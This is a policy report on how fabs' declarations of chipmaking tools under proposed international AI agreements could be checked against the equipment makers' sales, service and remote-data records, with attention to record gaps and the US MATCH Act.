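# Checking fabs' declarations of chipmaking tools against the equipment makers' own records

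## What fabs would declare, and why equipment makers can check it

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A small number of fabs make the processors that train and run AI systems, and several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would monitor or cap their output. Under such an agreement, a fab's operator or government might have to file a fab declaration listing the production machines in each fab. The companies that built the machines also install and service them, so they keep their own records of where each one went. Comparing those records with the declarations is one way to check whether the declarations are true. No AI agreement in force requires fab declarations or equipment makers' records, so the case for this method relies on public evidence about the machines, their makers and older arms-control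 treaties.

### What stands in a fab

Many AI chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD, own no fabs. They design chips and hire a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. A single fab can cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, according to a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Making one chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment.

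Most of that equipment repeats a short cycle many times, adding a layer of circuitry to the wafer each time. A coating machine, called a track, spreads a light-sensitive film over the wafer. A lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the film, and the track then develops the film into a stencil. An etch tool cuts through the gaps in the stencil into the material below, and a deposition tool lays down the next thin film. Between these steps, cleaning tools wash away residue, and inspection and measurement tools, known in the industry as process control, catch defects.

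A declaration would start with the scanners. They largely determine how fine a chip's features can be, and there are few enough to list one by one: ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, sold 418 lithography systems worldwide in 2024. Two kinds matter for AI chips. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light, sells for hundreds of millions of dollars and comes only from ASML. An immersion DUV scanner prints with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China, so Chinese fabs make their advanced chips with immersion DUV scanners, exposing the finest layers several times to match the detail of one EUV exposure. Each extra exposure brings more etching and deposition, which is a good reason to declare those tools too. A fab with many scanners and hardly any etch capacity would look odd.

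Five companies sell most of these machines: ASML, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The House committee's profiles of them divide the work roughly like this:

| Step | Suppliers among the five |
|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron |
| Etch | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
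| Cleaning | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Process control | KLA, Applied Materials |

Applied Materials has one of the widest product ranges, covering most steps except lithography and coating tracks. Someone checking a declaration can usually confirm a scanner with one company, but might have to ask three about an unexplained etch tool.

The committee estimates that the five companies have 80–85% of the equipment market. It compared their combined 2024 revenue, $97.5 billion, with a market total of $117.1 billion from the trade association SEMI, which gives 83%. But the revenue figure seems to include servicing, so the companies' share of machine sales alone may be lower. The committee says Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' "products and services" in 2024, or 39% of their worldwide revenue, which implies the same total of about $97.5 billion. The estimate is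 also rough because the companies' financial years do not line up.

The five have no record of a sale when a fab buys from one of their rivals. Among these rivals, the committee names Canon and Nikon, which compete with ASML in lithography. ASML holds about 83% of the lithography market as a whole, but Canon and Nikon have a significant share of the market for tools that make older generations of chip. The committee also names ACM Research and SiCarrier, which it counts as Chinese.

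### Why an AI agreement would want the list

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would limit AI training worldwide. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. They base their treatment of equipment on the difference between an AI chip, which typically serves for only a few years, and the capacity to manufacture chips, which can last for many more. They worry most about a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry as a member in good standing, and then withdraws. A list of that country's machines would be a much better guide to how fast it could make more chips than a list of the chips it already has.

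Older machines belong on the list as well. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has several hundred DUV lithography machines. It judges that they could almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026, which Huawei would package into AI accelerators. The paper argues for tighter export controls, not a treaty, but by its estimate a treaty declaration that covered only EUV scanners would miss China's output entirely.

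Inspectors could use the list to estimate what kind of chips a fab can make, and how many. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that finding an EUV scanner in a fab gives a fairly good idea of the kind of chips it can make. They add that the number of lithography machines, or even the building's floor area, could put an upper bound on how many chips the fab can produce.

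### Two lists, two sets of interests

A declaration that nobody can check is only as reliable as whoever files it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and finds no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. But the agency repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities that states had left out of their declarations. Baker counts four states where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared sites, and in three of them it started looking mainly or only because of tips from national intelligence services.

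Equipment makers could do part of the checking that would otherwise fall to intelligence services, because they keep installed-base records of the machines they have sold for their own business purposes. If a fab operator runs 30 immersion scanners but declares 24, and ASML reports delivering all 30 to that site, someone has to explain the missing six. To hide them, the operator would need ASML to omit the same six machines, and customs and export-licensing files in another country might still show them. The check can work even if neither party is especially trustworthy, as long as they are unlikely to tell the same lie about the same machines. Tax authorities rely on the same principle when they match an employee's return against the employer's payroll report.

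Baker gives a small nuclear example in which Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Whoever filled in those documents had no reason to know what Syria would later tell the IAEA.

A government that hides fab capacity benefits from doing so, while the equipment maker gains nothing directly. But the fab is the maker's customer, and a maker that earns much of its revenue in China has reasons not to embarrass Chinese buyers.

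How much the equipment makers' records help depends on the kind of cheating. Baker describes three ways a state could make AI chips in secret: using undeclared machines in a declared fab, using an undeclared fab, or declaring its machines truthfully but understating what they produce. The records can help expose hidden machines in either kind of fab because they link each machine to a location. This matters most for an undeclared fab, because inspectors can search a known building for an extra scanner but need a reason, such as a delivery address, to visit a building nobody has mentioned. The records are nearly useless for detecting understated output.

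### From machines to chips

When the lists agree, the checker knows that a particular machine went to a particular site. Working out a number of AI chips from that requires several more quantities, few of which are in the equipment maker's sales file.

The tool list alone doesn't determine how many AI chips a fab can make. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs for 7,000 hours a year, which gives 1.4 million exposures. That scanner can complete 35,000 wafers a year if a chip design needs 40 exposures per wafer, but only 20,000 if it needs 70. The list gives the number of scanners and their model, and the model determines the maximum speed. The hours, the exposures per wafer, the dies that fit on each wafer and the fraction of them that work all come from inside the fab, as does the split between AI chips and everything else, which may be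 the largest unknown.

That split is hard to determine because the same scanner can be used for very different products. The House committee gives the example of two ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which are useful for older 28-nanometre chips but can also help a fab get down to 7 nanometres, which is advanced enough for AI processors. Chinese companies have been stockpiling them, purportedly for older-generation fabs. The committee suspects that some may be going to advanced production, and a perfect match between the fabs' declarations and the equipment makers' records would not show whether they are.

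To become an AI chip, a logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces to three producers, and advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates. A count of scanners in logic fabs therefore gives an upper limit on AI chip output, possibly a very high one. Baker would use other methods to estimate actual output: instruments on the production machines or their power supply, monitoring of the materials a fab buys, and continuous checks at the gates for undeclared shipments. All of these still depend on knowing which machines to watch.

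### What the AI proposals say

Writers on AI verification have come close to proposing reports from equipment makers, and Baker comes closest. An appendix to his study imagines a treaty under which states keep an international organisation informed of the location, technical details and identifying number of each of their most advanced AI chips and each piece of equipment that produces them. Under his outline, certain production and storage sites upstream of the fabs would file accounting reports on chipmaking machines. The outline also includes monitoring of procurement and perhaps cameras at the most dominant suppliers. He also lists monitoring of fab suppliers' sales as a way to catch secret fabs.

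That is very nearly an equipment maker's report. But Baker labels the scheme "not a policy suggestion"; he wrote it to show that methods used in nuclear arms control could work for AI chips. The scheme's accounts also cover only machines that pass through a supplier's premises after the treaty starts. The outline does not ask suppliers to list what they sold before then, so the accounts would leave out every machine already in a fab on the first day.

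In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list many measures with rough feasibility ratings. Under chain of custody, firms would document the transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. In a separate entry, intelligence agencies and an international body would track major parts of that chain, including EUV machines. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this tracking as medium and estimate that it would take one to three years. They think fab inspections, with inventory audits and checks of claimed production capacity, could start in under a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. An inventory audit needs an inventory to start from, and the paper does not say that the company that built the tools should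 supply it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes similar measures, including restricted access to equipment such as EUV machines and inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the firmest rule on equipment. It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment broadly, from lithography, deposition and etch through to testing and advanced packaging. Article VI forbids any party to sell or transfer this equipment unless the treaty's technical body authorises and tracks the transaction. Transfers between members would need the consensus of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and transfers to non-members would be refused by default.

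Article VI does not require equipment makers to report anything, and it does not ask for a register of machines already in place. Article V, by contrast, gives states 120 days to submit a register of their larger chip clusters, with location, type, quantity and serial numbers where available, and requires them to update it at least every 90 days. A similar register of scanners would be far shorter. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and none of the other schemes is in force either.

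Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this draft treaty, the catalogue by Scher and Thiergart and the paper by Wasil and colleagues. Seven include a registry of AI chip locations, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. Their tables have no row for reporting by equipment makers, but they merged similar policies, so the tables could have left out a passing mention.

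They do see a use for tracking the machines. They argue that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. As dangerous systems come to need less computing power, simpler fabs would be enough, and tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips would then strengthen the controls. They also expect hidden data centres to become undetectable well before hidden fabs do. If they are right, equipment records are for now mainly a check on known fabs.

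## What equipment makers know about each installed tool

An equipment maker can contradict a false declaration only if it has a recent enough record of where each machine is. None of the five publishes its installed-base record, but their annual reports and support pages describe parts of the systems used to keep it. Much of the rest can be inferred from how large machines are ordinarily sold and repaired.

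Tokyo Electron's *統合報告書 2024* (2024), an annual report for investors, has the most useful description of what an equipment maker records about its installed tools. The company's engineers log their daily work on customers' machines in Service CRM, a database that Tokyo Electron manages centrally for the whole world. To speed up repairs, the company uses these logs to build search tools for past faults and an equipment *karte*, the Japanese word for a patient's medical chart. The logs are useful to a treaty body because a repair log makes sense only if the engineer has identified the machine. However, the report is the company's account of itself and gives no measure of how complete the charts are.

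### One machine, from order to scrap

The table lists the events that would normally leave a record in the maker's files for an etch tool with four chambers, the sealed units where it processes wafers. The timings are typical and vary with the contract.

| Event | Who writes the record | What it shows | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Maker's sales staff | Model, options and intended site | Months before delivery |
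| Export licence, if the sale needs one | Government, on the maker's application | Permission to supply a named user | Before shipment |
| Shipment | Maker and carrier | Serial number and delivery address | Same day |
| Installation and acceptance test | Maker's engineers, with the customer's signature | The tool stands in this fab and works | Weeks or months after delivery |
| Warranty repair | Maker's engineers | Place and condition on that date | Within days |
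| Service contract | Maker and customer | The customer still has the tool | At signing and renewal |
| Spare part | Maker's parts desk | Someone at this address wants parts for this model | Same day |
| Remote data | Tool's software | The tool is running, and how well | Seconds to a day, while the link is open |
| Upgrade | Maker's engineers | New configuration | Within days |
| Relocation | Maker's engineers, if the customer hires them | New site | At the move, otherwise at the next contact |
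| Retirement | Often nobody | – | Possibly never |

An order is weak evidence that a machine exists. Applied Materials' *2025 annual report* warns that customers may delay delivery or cancel before shipment. The company's backlog, which was $15 billion in October 2025, includes orders it has accepted in writing, shipped machines whose revenue it has not yet recorded, and future service fees. So a machine in Applied's backlog may be unbuilt or already in a customer's fab. The order is still worth keeping because it records the machine's configuration, the list of chambers and options that the customer paid for.

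A licence application gives a government some of this information, normally including the buyer and the place of use. A licence proves only that the maker had permission to ship, since the maker can then ship fewer machines than the licence allows, or none.

Delivery and sale can also fall months apart. Lam Research (2026) reports in its results for the quarter to June 2026 that customers in Japan do not take title to a machine until they accept it. Until then, Lam carries the machine in its own accounts as inventory. At the end of that quarter, Lam expected about $490 million of future revenue from such shipments. A treaty would have to require Lam to list the tools it had delivered, because a list of tools sold would omit all these machines.

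The customer's acceptance of a tool is probably the best single entry in the maker's file. By then the maker's engineers have assembled the machine in the fab and run test wafers through it, and the customer has signed. Payment often depends on the signature, so neither side has much reason to be vague about the date. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, mentions a similar demonstration at a customer's fab, in which the company showed that its EXE:5200B EUV scanner met its full specification.

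Acceptance establishes the machine's location and condition on one date, but the fab may run the machine for decades afterwards. KLA's tools have a median life of 24 years, according to *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026), a digest of KLA's presentations by the financial-data service Quartr. How much the maker learns about a machine in those years depends mainly on whether the customer keeps calling the maker.

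### The service years

Repairs are free during the warranty, so the customer has good reason to call the equipment maker. After that, the customer can buy a service contract, pay for each repair, or do the work itself.

Service contracts produce the most regular evidence. Tokyo Electron offers several kinds, with fixed or usage-based fees, and the broadest covers maintenance, spare parts and repairs. It also stations engineers permanently in some customers' fabs, where they will notice if a machine they work beside every week disappears. At KLA, more than 75% of service revenue comes from multi-year contracts, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor presentation summary*. Those contracts last more than three years on average, and customers renew over 95% of them. Applied gets more than two-thirds of its core service revenue (recurring services and parts) from subscriptions.

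These percentages are shares of revenue, but a treaty body would want shares of machines, and the two can differ. Suppose a maker has 100 tools in the field. Fifty are under contracts worth $100,000 a year each, and the owners of the other fifty spend $30,000 a year per tool on occasional repairs and parts. Contracts bring in 77% of the revenue but cover half the tools. The gap could be wider, since some owners may buy nothing from the maker. KLA and Applied may well have contracts on most of their machines, but the published shares aren't enough to show it.

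Tokyo Electron's *有価証券報告書* (2025), its annual securities filing, lists separate subsidiaries that sell and maintain its equipment in Shanghai, Taiwan, Korea, Singapore, the United States and Europe. An employee of the Shanghai company therefore probably makes the first entry for a machine in China in the global database. The head office in Tokyo relies on that employee to enter the right machine and site.

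Spare parts give the maker weaker evidence. ASML says it meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours, partly by storing parts close to customers' machines. A parts order gives the maker an address and a type of machine on that date. It doesn't prove which machine received the part, and the fab may be building up a stock. A returned used part is somewhat better evidence, because somebody had to take it out of a machine. ASML reuses 90% of the parts that return from customers and its own factory, so it must at least have a process for receiving and sorting them.

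Upgrades change what a machine can do without changing its serial number or location. ASML's *Financial performance*, another part of the 2025 annual report, describes so many field upgrades of NXE:3800E scanners that a substantial part of EUV revenue moved from new machines to the installed base. The NXE:3800E exposes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model. Lam's upgrade revenue rose by more than 90% in 2025, driven by spending by flash memory makers. If a fab declares its machines by the model names on the original invoices, its list and the maker's may agree on the number of machines, and both may understate the fab's capacity. The maker's upgrade entries can correct this, provided the maker did the work.

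When a machine moves, ASML learns the new address straight away if the customer buys its relocation service. The service includes planning, engineers and the rental of special tooling, and ASML can refurbish or upgrade the machine as part of the same project. If the customer hires another firm, ASML's file keeps the old address until a later visit or parts order corrects it. Resale and bans on servicing leave addresses out of date for much longer.

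Retirement is the event that makers are least likely to see. Tokyo Electron, which sells replacement tools, says that makers normally end support seven or eight years after they stop producing a model, when parts become scarce, and that owners then scrap the tool and buy its successor. But in the same passage it advertises a programme that keeps tools running for 15 years or more after production ends, partly for fabs whose rules on changing a production process make it hard to replace a machine. And if half of KLA's tools last longer than 24 years, a maker cannot safely assume that a machine is gone because support has lapsed. It would need a scrap certificate, a trade-in or a visit to confirm that.

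### What a connected tool sends its maker

Remote data could close some of these gaps, since a tool can send it every day without a visit from an engineer. In an interview that SEMI published during the pandemic, Tokyo Electron described secured connections through which its engineers could remotely read a tool's parameters and logs or change its set-up. Parameters are settings and sensor readings, such as gas flow or temperature. Logs are time-stamped lists of what the tool did and which faults occurred. The company had to expand this remote support because travel restrictions kept its engineers from visiting customers, which suggests that it had relied much more on visits before then.

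Several of the five now sell services based on such data. Tokyo Electron analyses data from customers' machines to predict when important parts will fail, and Tokyo Electron (2025) also announced Epsira, a system that links equipment data with the customer's site. ASML offers software for finding lost productivity in a customer's fab. On an earnings call in early 2026, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, promised predictive maintenance and "precise global fleet matching", according to Statementdog's transcript, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Fleet matching means making tools of the same type behave alike wherever they are, which would be hard without comparable data from each tool.

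All of these are descriptions of products on sale. None gives the number of machines connected, and a company has an interest in making its newest service sound universal. The descriptions do show that the technology exists and that some customers allow it.

The fab usually decides what data the equipment maker receives from an installed tool. It owns the tool, which sits inside the fab's network, so data can reach the maker only through a connection the fab permits. The fab can open that connection for a single repair and close it afterwards. It can also let the maker's engineers read the logs on site without taking any data out.

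Many fabs strictly limit equipment makers' access to tool data and remote connections, for commercial and security reasons unrelated to arms control. A tool's settings contain the recipe for a step in the fab's process, which the fab may have spent years refining, and the maker also sells to the fab's competitors. Wafer counts would reveal output and perhaps market share. A link that lets a distant engineer change a tool's set-up could also let an intruder do so, and ASML estimates that an idle machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute.

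A treaty would need much less data than the makers want for maintenance. A serial number, a date and a signal that the machine had run would be enough to show that it still existed, without any recipe or wafer count. It is hard to predict whether a fab would accept even that, because it would have to trust the software to send nothing more.

Remote data is also limited evidence of where a tool is. The maker infers the site from the customer connection that carried the data, so if a firm linked several buildings through one network, the data might not show which building the tool was in. Missing data is even harder to interpret, because the maker could not tell from it whether the fab had closed the link, switched the tool off for a month, moved it or scrapped it.

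### Why lithography is different

ASML appears to have closer contact with its customers' machines than the etch and deposition companies do. At the end of 2025 it reported that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest type of EUV scanner, High NA, a number it must have read from the machines or received from the customers. ASML also attributes part of that year's growth in service revenue to certain customers using lithography tools more heavily, which suggests that some fees depend on how much a scanner runs and that ASML can measure this.

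The difference has practical causes. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025, few enough to give each one individual attention, and a fab can't easily keep one running without ASML's engineers and parts. Etch and deposition tools are far more numerous, and a fab's own technicians can do much of the routine cleaning and part-changing. Older DUV scanners probably fall in between. ASML sold 279 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025, and experienced fabs have maintained the older models for many years.

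KLA's machines inspect wafers for defects, so their data bears directly on yield, the share of chips that work, which is one of a chipmaker's most sensitive numbers. KLA may therefore see rather little of what its tools measure, though it may have an excellent record of where they are, since so many of its customers renew their contracts.

### The five companies compared

Equipment makers' service revenue is better evidence than their product descriptions that they keep records of installed tools. A company can hardly bill billions a year for parts and repairs without knowing which customers have its machines and where to send engineers. But the revenue doesn't show that the records are complete, because it doesn't cover owners who pay the maker nothing.

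The table compares the public figures. ASML's and Applied's come from their own documents, as do Tokyo Electron's counts of machines and engineers. Tokyo Electron's service revenue comes from Envalith, a third-party report on its results. Lam's figures come from the transcript of its earnings call, and KLA's come from Quartr's two summaries.

| Company | Unit | Installed base | Service revenue | Share under contract | Support staff |
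|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Systems | "Thousands" | €8.2 billion (2025) | – | About 10,000 |
| Applied Materials | – | "Large, global" | $6.4 billion (year to October 2025) | Over two-thirds of core service revenue | – |
| Lam Research | Chambers | Over 100,000 (end of 2025) | $7.2 billion (2025) | – | – |
| Tokyo Electron | Units ever shipped | Over 96,000 (March 2025) | ¥626 billion (year to March 2026) | – | About 5,300 field engineers (2024) |
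| KLA | Tools | Over 57,000 (2026) | Over $2.5 billion (2024) | Over 75% of service revenue | Over 1,600 applications engineers |

The cells in each column mostly measure different things. Tokyo Electron's 96,000 is the number of machines it has ever shipped, including those scrapped long ago. The total was about 92,000 a year earlier, and the company adds 4,000 to 6,000 a year. Because scrapped machines are never subtracted, the total is an upper limit on the number still in use, but it gives little idea of how much lower the true number is.

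Service revenue is just as mixed. Lam's figure includes spare parts, upgrades and new Reliant machines, which serve fabs making less advanced chips. Applied's included new equipment for 200-millimetre wafers, an older and smaller size, until the end of its 2025 financial year. Applied Materials' *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Earnings Presentation* (2025) reports service revenue of $1.625 billion for that year's last quarter with this equipment included, and forecasts about $1.52 billion for the next quarter without it. Tokyo Electron's equivalent includes used equipment and modifications, according to AllMind's transcript, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. KLA has the cleanest figure, since more than 99% of its service revenue comes from supporting machines that customers already have. Its smaller total is therefore not evidence that it keeps poorer records.

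The staff numbers don't measure how many people work on customers' sites. ASML's 10,000 covers all its customer support employees, who do more than 30 kinds of job. Tokyo Electron's 5,300 are field engineers, the closest match to the people who would see a machine in person, though only some of them are based inside a fab. KLA's applications engineers help customers use its tools and may or may not repair them.

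### Chambers and tools

Lam's practice of counting chambers causes the most trouble for anyone comparing lists. Many etch and deposition tools have a central frame that passes wafers between several chambers, which can treat different wafers at the same time. Counting chambers makes sense for Lam because each one wears out parts, but a fab operator asked to declare its tools would naturally count frames. Quartr's summary of KLA's presentation puts the scale at "thousands of chambers and hundreds of tools per fab".

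Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fab declares 25 Lam etch tools and Lam reports 100 chambers at that site. The two figures agree if each tool has four chambers. But the fab could have hidden five tools and still match Lam's total, because 30 tools, ten with four chambers and twenty with three, also have 100 chambers.

An honest fab can come under suspicion the same way. Suppose it has 25 tools with four chambers each and buys ten more chambers to fit onto frames it already owns. Lam's chamber count rises to 110 while the declared number of tools stays at 25. A checker who assumed four chambers per tool would look for two or three machines that don't exist.

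A configuration record settles both cases by listing each frame's serial number, the chambers attached to it and the date of any change. In the first case, Lam's list would have 30 frames and the fab's would have 25, so the checker could ask about the five serial numbers missing from the fab's list. In the second, both lists would have the same 25 frames, and Lam's entries for the ten added chambers would explain the rise. Matching frames is safer than matching chambers, because a fab's technicians might move a chamber between frames without telling the maker. The declaration should still list the chambers, because ten extra ones can raise a fab's etching capacity by up to a tenth without adding a tool.

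Lam's 100,000 chambers can't be compared directly with KLA's 57,000 tools. Lam's chambers would make 25,000 tools at four chambers each, or 50,000 at two, and the total doesn't show which is closer to the actual number of tools.

This problem mostly doesn't arise with scanners, since ASML and a fab would both count whole machines. A reporting form would still need to define "system". ASML gives its 2025 sales as 535 systems in one place and 327 lithography systems in another, because the larger figure includes machines that measure and inspect wafers.

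## When the records are incomplete or out of date

An equipment maker's record of a machine goes out of date when the maker loses contact with the machine's owner. This happens everywhere for ordinary commercial reasons, probably most often with older tools, but governments can also forbid the contact. Since October 2022, US rules have stopped American companies from servicing tools in the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, and Congress may soon extend the restriction to ASML and Tokyo Electron. Such bans are probably the largest cause of bad records for an AI agreement, because they apply to the fabs whose tools a checker would most want to count.

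### Tools that move

A fab that no longer needs a tool may sell it to a broker, who resells it to another fab, sometimes in another country. The maker's file then has the right serial number and model but the wrong owner and address. If both fabs file honest declarations, a checker can resolve this quickly, because the serial number missing from the first fab's declaration appears in the second's. If the second fab hides the tool, the only leads are the first fab's word that it sold the tool and the broker's invoice. The tool may also have passed through two or three brokers, each of whom knows only the next.

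An agreement could require anyone selling a used tool to name the buyer to a registry before the tool leaves, much as many countries do for used cars. Brokers would have to report too, and their warehouses would have to count as sites. Otherwise a tool could disappear from every list during a year in storage. Some second owners will contact the maker anyway, because they need parts or a software licence in their own name, and the maker could ask for the serial number and address before supplying either.

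Moving a tool between two fabs of the same company is harder to detect, because it produces no invoice and may not cross a border. US lawmakers want to stop Chinese chipmakers from buying tools for older fabs and later moving them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The article gives no example of such a move.

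Suppose a chipmaker has 30 immersion scanners in an older fab and 10 in an advanced one, and moves eight to the advanced fab. ASML's and the chipmaker's totals are both still 40, but the advanced fab now has 80% more scanners. A checker can detect the move only by comparing the lists site by site, and only if ASML's addresses are current.

ASML's records would often show that a scanner had moved, since a fab would normally want ASML's engineers to reinstall it. If another firm moved an etch tool, the tool's maker might learn of it only later, when the original fab stopped ordering parts or an engineer arrived for a repair and found an empty space. Inspectors could look for empty spaces too, because confirming that a scanner has left a known room is much easier than finding out where it went. If operators had to give notice of every move, with serial numbers, inspectors could check both the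 old and new locations.

### Tools that leave the maker's care

When a service contract lapses, the maker stops adding entries to its file, though the existing ones stay accurate at first. Even a maker with loyal customers could lose track of many tools this way. If 95% of customers renewed every three years, roughly KLA's rates, and none who left came back, about 30% of tools would be off contract by their 24th year, the median life of a KLA tool. The true figure could be lower, since some customers return, or higher, since owners of old tools may drop out faster.

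Much of the remedy takes little effort. A serial-level report, which lists one machine per line, could include the date and type of the maker's last contact about each machine, such as a visit, a parts order or a data transfer. A checker could then tell old entries from recent ones and send someone to read the serial plates on a sample of the tools with old entries.

Many owners who stop using the maker's maintenance service hire an independent firm, which keeps its own records of the tools. An agreement could require these firms to report the serial number and site of each tool they work on, but this would be harder to enforce than a duty on five large equipment makers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* also describes makers' use of subcontracted field engineers as common in the industry and says that in China the subcontractors would inevitably be Chinese companies.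 Part of what a maker knows about a Chinese fab may therefore already come from a local firm.

Unauthorised parts are also "rampant", according to ChinaTalk. If an independent firm fits such a part or an upgrade, the maker's record of the tool's configuration becomes wrong, even if its record of the tool's location is right. The error would show up if a fab declared, or an inspector found, a feature that the maker's record lacks.

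Owners also strip some old tools for parts to keep others running. If a fab has ten scanners and keeps eight running with parts from the other two, ASML's records would list ten, while the fab could honestly declare either eight working scanners or ten on the floor. The fab could also claim to have stripped two scanners that it had moved to another building. To prevent this, the agreement could keep a stripped machine on the list, marked as a source of parts, until an inspector had seen what was left of it. Serial numbers on major components would also help. A scanner's projection lens is very hard to replace, so finding one machine's lens inside another would be good evidence that the first had been stripped.

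If one etch tool stops sending data, it may be broken, but if every tool in the building stops sending data on the same afternoon, someone has probably changed the network settings. An engineer can often fill the gap at the next visit, because a tool normally keeps its own log while disconnected. The log would show roughly how much the tool ran in the missing months, unless the owner had wiped or altered it.

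### The American service ban

The October 2022 rules bar "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies, from supporting the production of advanced chips at Chinese fabs without a licence. The Netherlands and Japan have not adopted the same restriction. ChinaTalk reports that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA cannot service tools in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still service lithography, deposition and etch tools there.

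The five companies therefore know very different amounts about the same building. An ASML engineer may have worked on a scanner there this week, and a Tokyo Electron engineer on the coating track beside it, while Lam's last entry for an etch tool in the next room may be four years old. Yet Lam's records for an older Chinese fab, where the ban doesn't apply, may be complete and up to date. This makes averages misleading. If 90% of a company's Chinese entries were recent, its records would look up to date, even if the other 10% covered every Chinese fab that makes AI chips.

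The ban also gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to mislead the American companies. An operator that moves an American tool from an older fab to an advanced one would lose service if it admitted the move, so it is better off saying nothing and having parts sent to the old address. The parts orders would then seem to confirm that the tool was still at the older fab. This is an inference from the incentives, and the scale of the problem is unknown.

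The US government could fill some of the gaps in the records by licensing equipment makers' engineers to visit fabs only to read serial numbers. But fabs admit these engineers because they fix machines, and would have little reason to admit one who wasn't allowed to do repairs. China's government would probably have to order fabs to let them in, and an agreement could require it to give that order.

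### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would put ASML and Tokyo Electron under restrictions like the American ones. Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led a companion bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would ban exports of certain "chokepoint" tools to any buyer in China, including every immersion DUV scanner and some etch and deposition tools. It would exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run. An amendment later dropped a general ban on cryogenic etch tools, which work at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

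The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would apply stricter rules to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, the sites of Chinese equipment makers, and all sites belonging to five named companies. The five are SMIC, China's largest chipmaker; Hua Hong, another foundry; the memory makers CXMT and YMTC; and Huawei, which designs AI processors. The rules would restrict nearly all equipment containing American technology, along with servicing. Naming the companies in law would remove the Commerce Department's discretion to judge each subsidiary separately.

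Both bills define servicing broadly, to include repair, installation, calibration, training, diagnosis and software updates, whether done in the fab or remotely.

The bill would first have US diplomats ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt the same controls. If they had not done so after 150 days, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, on the grounds that the machines rely on American technology. Under the House bill, any amount of controlled American content would be enough for the US rules to apply.

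The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April 2026. Baumgartner had offered a less strict version for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Negotiators had softened the servicing rule by December.

| Provision | Bills as introduced | Baumgartner's April text | December version, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
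| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days | Eight months |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | – |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of refusing it | Licence needed | US permission needed, no outright ban |

The April text is less clear about servicing than the table suggests. Its operative clause requires only a licence. But the text also requires officials to certify each year that servicing applications are "reviewed under the same standard", directly after a clause on exports that presumes refusal. An official who wanted to refuse every servicing application could probably cite that wording. ChinaTalk describes the controls as nearly permanent once enacted, though both House texts would expire after five years.

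In July, senators put the MATCH Act in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, as Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December 2026, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act was likely to become law.

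The Dutch government opposed the bill through November and called its reach over ASML's business in China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He also said that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

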